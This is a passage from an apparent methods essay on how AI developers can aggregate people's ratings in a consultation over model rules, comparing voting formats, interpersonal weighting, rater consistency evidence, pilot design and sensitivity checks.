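A wins the majority vote, and it would also beat B or C alone by three to two. The vote treats every preference as equally strong, even though each of the three people who prefer A to B gains 1 if the developer chooses A over B, and each of the other two loses 6. A also wins with a linear budget, because people who want to influence the result put all their points on their favorite. If they instead divided their points in proportion to their values, B would win with 195 points, against 180 for A and 125 for C.

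We rescale the ratings by dividing each person's values by their highest value, which is 3 for the first group and 10 for the second. This assumes that everyone cares equally about the difference between their best and worst rules. B then wins because it is a good second choice for all five people.

In quadratic voting, people cast votes in proportion to their values until they run out of credits. For the first group, the square root of 3² + 2² is 3.61, so each person casts 10 × 3/3.61 = 8.32 votes for A and 10 × 2/3.61 = 5.55 for B. For the second group, the square root of 6² + 10² is 11.66, so each person casts 5.14 votes for B and 8.57 for C. B wins again. Giving everyone equal credits rescales each person's values so that their squares add up to the same total.

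The raw sum assumes that one point means the same to everyone. On that assumption, the two people who want C have much more at stake than the other three, and C wins even though it does nothing for the majority.

B can also win on a ballot that doesn't record strength of preference. If people approve every rule they consider better than no rule, B gets five approvals, A three and C two. Using this ballot requires assuming that the line between better and worse than no rule means the same for everyone.

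### How much one person's point counts

A single number accounts for most of these differences. Let $w$ be the value of one point from either of the two people who favor C, relative to one point from any of the other three. The totals are then

$$A = 9 \qquad B = 6 + 12w \qquad C = 20w$$

A wins if $w$ is below 0.25, B wins if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and C wins if it is higher. The raw sum sets $w$ at 1, so C wins. B wins under the other four methods. Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 gives a $w$ of 3/10, and quadratic voting gives 3.61/11.66, or about 0.31. Equalizing the variance of each person's values gives 0.30, and making each person's values add up to 1 gives 0.31.

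The last four methods all pick B because each gives everyone roughly equal influence, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence for B. A developer who thinks either group's points could be worth up to twice as much as the other's should consider values of $w$ from 0.5 to 2. That range rules out A but doesn't settle the choice between B and C.

### Stating the basis for comparison in advance

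Any of the three rules can win depending on the method, so a developer who chooses the method after seeing the answers can choose the winner. Before collecting data, the developer should therefore publish what the consultation will treat as equal between people, and why. It might state that every participant has equal influence across the ten questions, which is a claim about fairness. If it states that one point represents the same benefit to everyone, it needs evidence, because that is a claim about people's lives.

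The developer should also settle the list of options and the rule for merging similar ones. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change which response a reward model favors. In the five-person example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, so ordinary reward-model training ranks A first. If the developer adds a reworded copy of B that everyone likes slightly less, B's win rate rises to 67% and B overtakes A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

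### Choosing a format

The format should fit the stated basis. The table compares the main methods:

| Method | Burden on participants | Resistance to exaggeration | What it treats as equal between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Lowest | High with two options | Every preference, however strong |
| Strength labels | A few seconds per pair | Low, though a short scale limits the effect | Each label |
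| Importance ratings | About 30 seconds more than a plain scale for ten questions | Low | Each point on the scale |
| Ratings rescaled for each person | Same as importance ratings | Moderate | Each person's range |
| Quadratic voting | About two minutes more than a plain scale for ten questions | Moderate | Each person's total strength of preference |
| Linear budget | Light for five options, heavy for 20 | Low, because points go to favorites | Each person's total points |
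| Willingness to pay | 6% to 10% longer than only choosing | Low if nobody has to pay | Each dollar |
| Response times | None | Low if people know about the timing | Each person's caution |

The times for importance ratings and quadratic voting come from Cavaillé and colleagues, and the quadratic voting time includes the explanatory video. They lost 10% of attempted responses with quadratic voting, counting dropouts and people who started more than once, compared with 4% for the other two methods. They suspect that delays in switching between two survey platforms caused some of the losses.

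A method with "moderate" resistance can still be manipulated. In the five-person example, when ratings are rescaled, one of A's supporters can make A win by rating B at 0 instead of 2, which lowers B's total from 3.2 to 2.5, below A's 3.0. Under quadratic voting, the same person can make A win by spending every credit on A. With the raw sum on a scale up to 10, two of A's supporters would have to raise their ratings of A to 10.

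A developer who wants people to have equal influence over several questions can use quadratic voting or rescaled ratings. A developer who wants the greatest total benefit needs a common unit for comparing benefits between people, which none of these formats provides without a further assumption. For that goal, the best option is probably ratings that describe each level by its consequences, like the strength labels suggested earlier.

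Some evidence favors finer or more flexible scales. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how people rate text and audio, recommends keeping continuous ratings where possible because they preserve strength of preference. In *How do you feel?* (2023), people judging an AI system's decisions about hate speech agreed more with one another when they used magnitude estimation, choosing their own numbers to express ratios, than when they used a 100-level scale. But people can agree about which mistakes are worse even when those mistakes affect them to different degrees.

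Pairwise choices reduce differences in how people use numbers, but people still differ in habits such as how often they declare a tie. When Zhao and colleagues had art experts compare paintings, some never declared a tie, while one did so in 26% of comparisons. A pilot can reveal such habits before they affect a real decision.

### Checking whether people have stable preferences

Before adding up anyone's answers, the developer needs to know whether people would give similar answers again. Otherwise, even a sophisticated method may produce a result that reflects only noise. Methods that equalize influence are especially vulnerable to noise. Suppose a participant with no opinion means to rate all three rules 5, but her finger slips and she gives C a 6. In a raw sum, she gives C a one-point advantage. After rescaling, her ratings become 0, 0 and 1, and she has as much influence in favor of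 C as someone whose health depends on it.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues report that one person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. They looked for this kind of instability in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

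By this measure, 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent. An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

These figures overstate how often people contradict themselves, because many of the pairs aren't true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM's smaller set, only 65 had the same response as well as the same prompt, and people can reasonably rate different responses differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs involved requests that the researchers expected people to rate differently.

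Among the other 281 pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, the rate of differences above 30 points depended on the subject. It was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by 15 points. This could mean that the wording swayed people, or that the requests weren't equivalent, since only one researcher made that judgment.

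PRISM provides a stricter test in 44 cases where someone rated the same response from the same model more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers sorted them by their likely cause:

- **No real preference:** 25 cases, such as the greeting.
- **A preference made up on the spot:** 14 cases, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated 87 and 54.
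- **A mistake in using the task:** 4 cases, such as a fairly high rating for a response that only repeated the prompt.
- **A genuine but unsettled view:** 1 case, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

None of the four cases about contested values fell into the first category. This offers only limited reassurance about public consultations, because the researchers decided partly from the subject whether someone could plausibly have a preference. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is.

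The finding that inconsistent people judged requests less harmful uses another measure of consistency. This measure divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 therefore looks consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can look inconsistent. A developer who removed people with high scores on this measure might remove careful participants and shift the result toward strictness.

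The evidence that removing people changes majority judgments is also limited, because it comes from simulations that drew only five raters for each request. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority's judgment for 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Personal characteristics such as age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid inconsistent raters by screening participants in advance.

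### Evidence from repeated questions

Studies that repeat the same question give clearer evidence, though most are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that people make mistakes independently and equally often each time, this implies that about 20% of individual choices were mistakes.

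"Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" answers in later tests. This is some evidence that strength labels contain information about how settled a preference is.

Contested questions may produce less stable answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeatedly asked 52 people about the same six moral scenarios, three of them controversial. Only five gave the same answer every time, and answers to the controversial scenarios were significantly less stable than answers to the others.

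However, people can disagree with each other and still hold stable views. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters often disagreed about how similar two responses were, but when they saw the same pair again, their ratings never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. One point on that scale is equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point scale, which would count as inconsistent under Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point limit. How stable people appear to be therefore depends strongly on the limit chosen.

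People may also change their answers for good reasons. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that repeated surveys include real changes of opinion, so they understate how reliable people's answers are. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one community member rated some images again after six months, and the new ratings agreed only moderately with the old ones. The paper attributes the changes to the rater's growing sensitivity to errors in how the images represented people.

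There is little direct evidence on whether strength of preference stays stable over time. Cavaillé and colleagues asked participants the ten policy questions again after four months, but they don't report how closely each person's two sets of answers matched. The later answers led to the same conclusions about which method best predicted behavior, which supports their comparison of methods but doesn't show that individuals kept the same priorities.

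### Running a pilot

A pilot should repeat some questions word for word and reword others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between. In a 40-question survey, that is two or three repeats. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, which is too many to be practical in most consultations. But if 100 people each repeat two questions, that could be enough to estimate how often people give the same answer twice, to within about 6 percentage points.

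Adding participants makes the average less noisy, but it doesn't give people preferences they lack. For audio clips, *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that moderate reliability required three raters and good reliability required nine. Reliability here measures agreement among raters, so a consultation on a divisive question could have low reliability even if everyone held a firm view.

The pilot should also check whether people have thought about the question. A supporter of the medical rule may give the same answer every week without realizing that some users have no doctor. The developer can show participants the main arguments on each side, ask again, and record how many change their answer or its reported strength. For the most thorough checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews with 10 to 20 people, which can show whether participants understand the question the same way.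 Participants should have an "unsure" option, separate from a neutral answer, so that they don't have to invent a preference.

A final check is whether people with more at stake report stronger preferences, as they did in quadratic voting on equal pay and parental leave. Cavaillé and colleagues report the same pattern in their appendix for gun control (by gun ownership), affirmative action (by race) and the minimum wage (by low pay). In a consultation on the medical rule, the developer could ask participants whether they have access to a doctor and see whether those without one report stronger opposition. If they don't, the question may be measuring something other than strength of preference, or people may have become used to going without help.

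### Recomputing the result

After the main consultation, the developer should calculate the result on the announced basis and then vary the assumptions. The developer will learn most by finding where the winner changes, as with $w$ above, and less by trying several similar normalizations.

Adding up ratings also assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in benefit, which may not be true. Changing the spacing of the scale tests whether the result depends on this. If we replace every value in the five-person example with its square root, the totals become 5.2 for A, 9.1 for B and 6.3 for C. B now wins instead of C, which had the highest raw total, although each person's order of preference stays the same. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined this risk in leading economics journals and found that scales for attitudes and preferences are about as vulnerable to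 reversals as wellbeing scales. Results with stronger statistical support were less likely to reverse.

The developer should also test whether the result depends on who happened to take part. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows why the test must treat people, not just ratings, as the sample. Its three raters, whose average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, judged eight AI systems on 290 items. A test that ignored how the raters differed over particular systems gave very strong evidence that the systems differed (P < 10⁻¹⁶), but one that treated the raters as a sample from a larger population gave no such evidence (P = 0.76).

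To apply this to a consultation, the developer can repeatedly draw participants at random, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculate the winner each time. Suppose the five people come from a public in which 60% share the first group's values and 40% share the second's. Rescaled ratings pick B only when a sample of five includes two or three people from the first group, which happens 58% of the time. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty from sampling but not the disagreement over $w$.

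Finally, the developer can compare the result with and without the participants whose answers to repeated questions varied most. If the winner changes, the developer should report both results instead of quietly excluding those participants, because the rule will still affect them even if their answers contain little information.

### Publishing the counts and the strengths

A report on the five-person consultation could state that three people prefer A to the other rules, two prefer C, and all five prefer B to no rule. It could then give each method's totals and explain that B wins when one point from C's supporters is worth between 0.25 and 0.75 of a point from A's supporters. A report on the medical rule could give the 60 to 40 vote and the exchange rate between supporters' and opponents' units at which the verdict changes.

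If the developer reports the headcount beside the weighted result, readers can see when a minority has prevailed and how much of its success depends on the comparison between people. The developer should still follow the basis announced at the start, unless the pilot or the main data show that the answers can't support it. It can then use a headcount, look for a compromise or ask a better question.

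Other people can check these calculations only if the published data group each participant's answers under an anonymous code. Removing names may not protect a small group with unusual stakes, such as people who describe a rare illness. The developer can publish broader categories for them and let an independent researcher check the full data.
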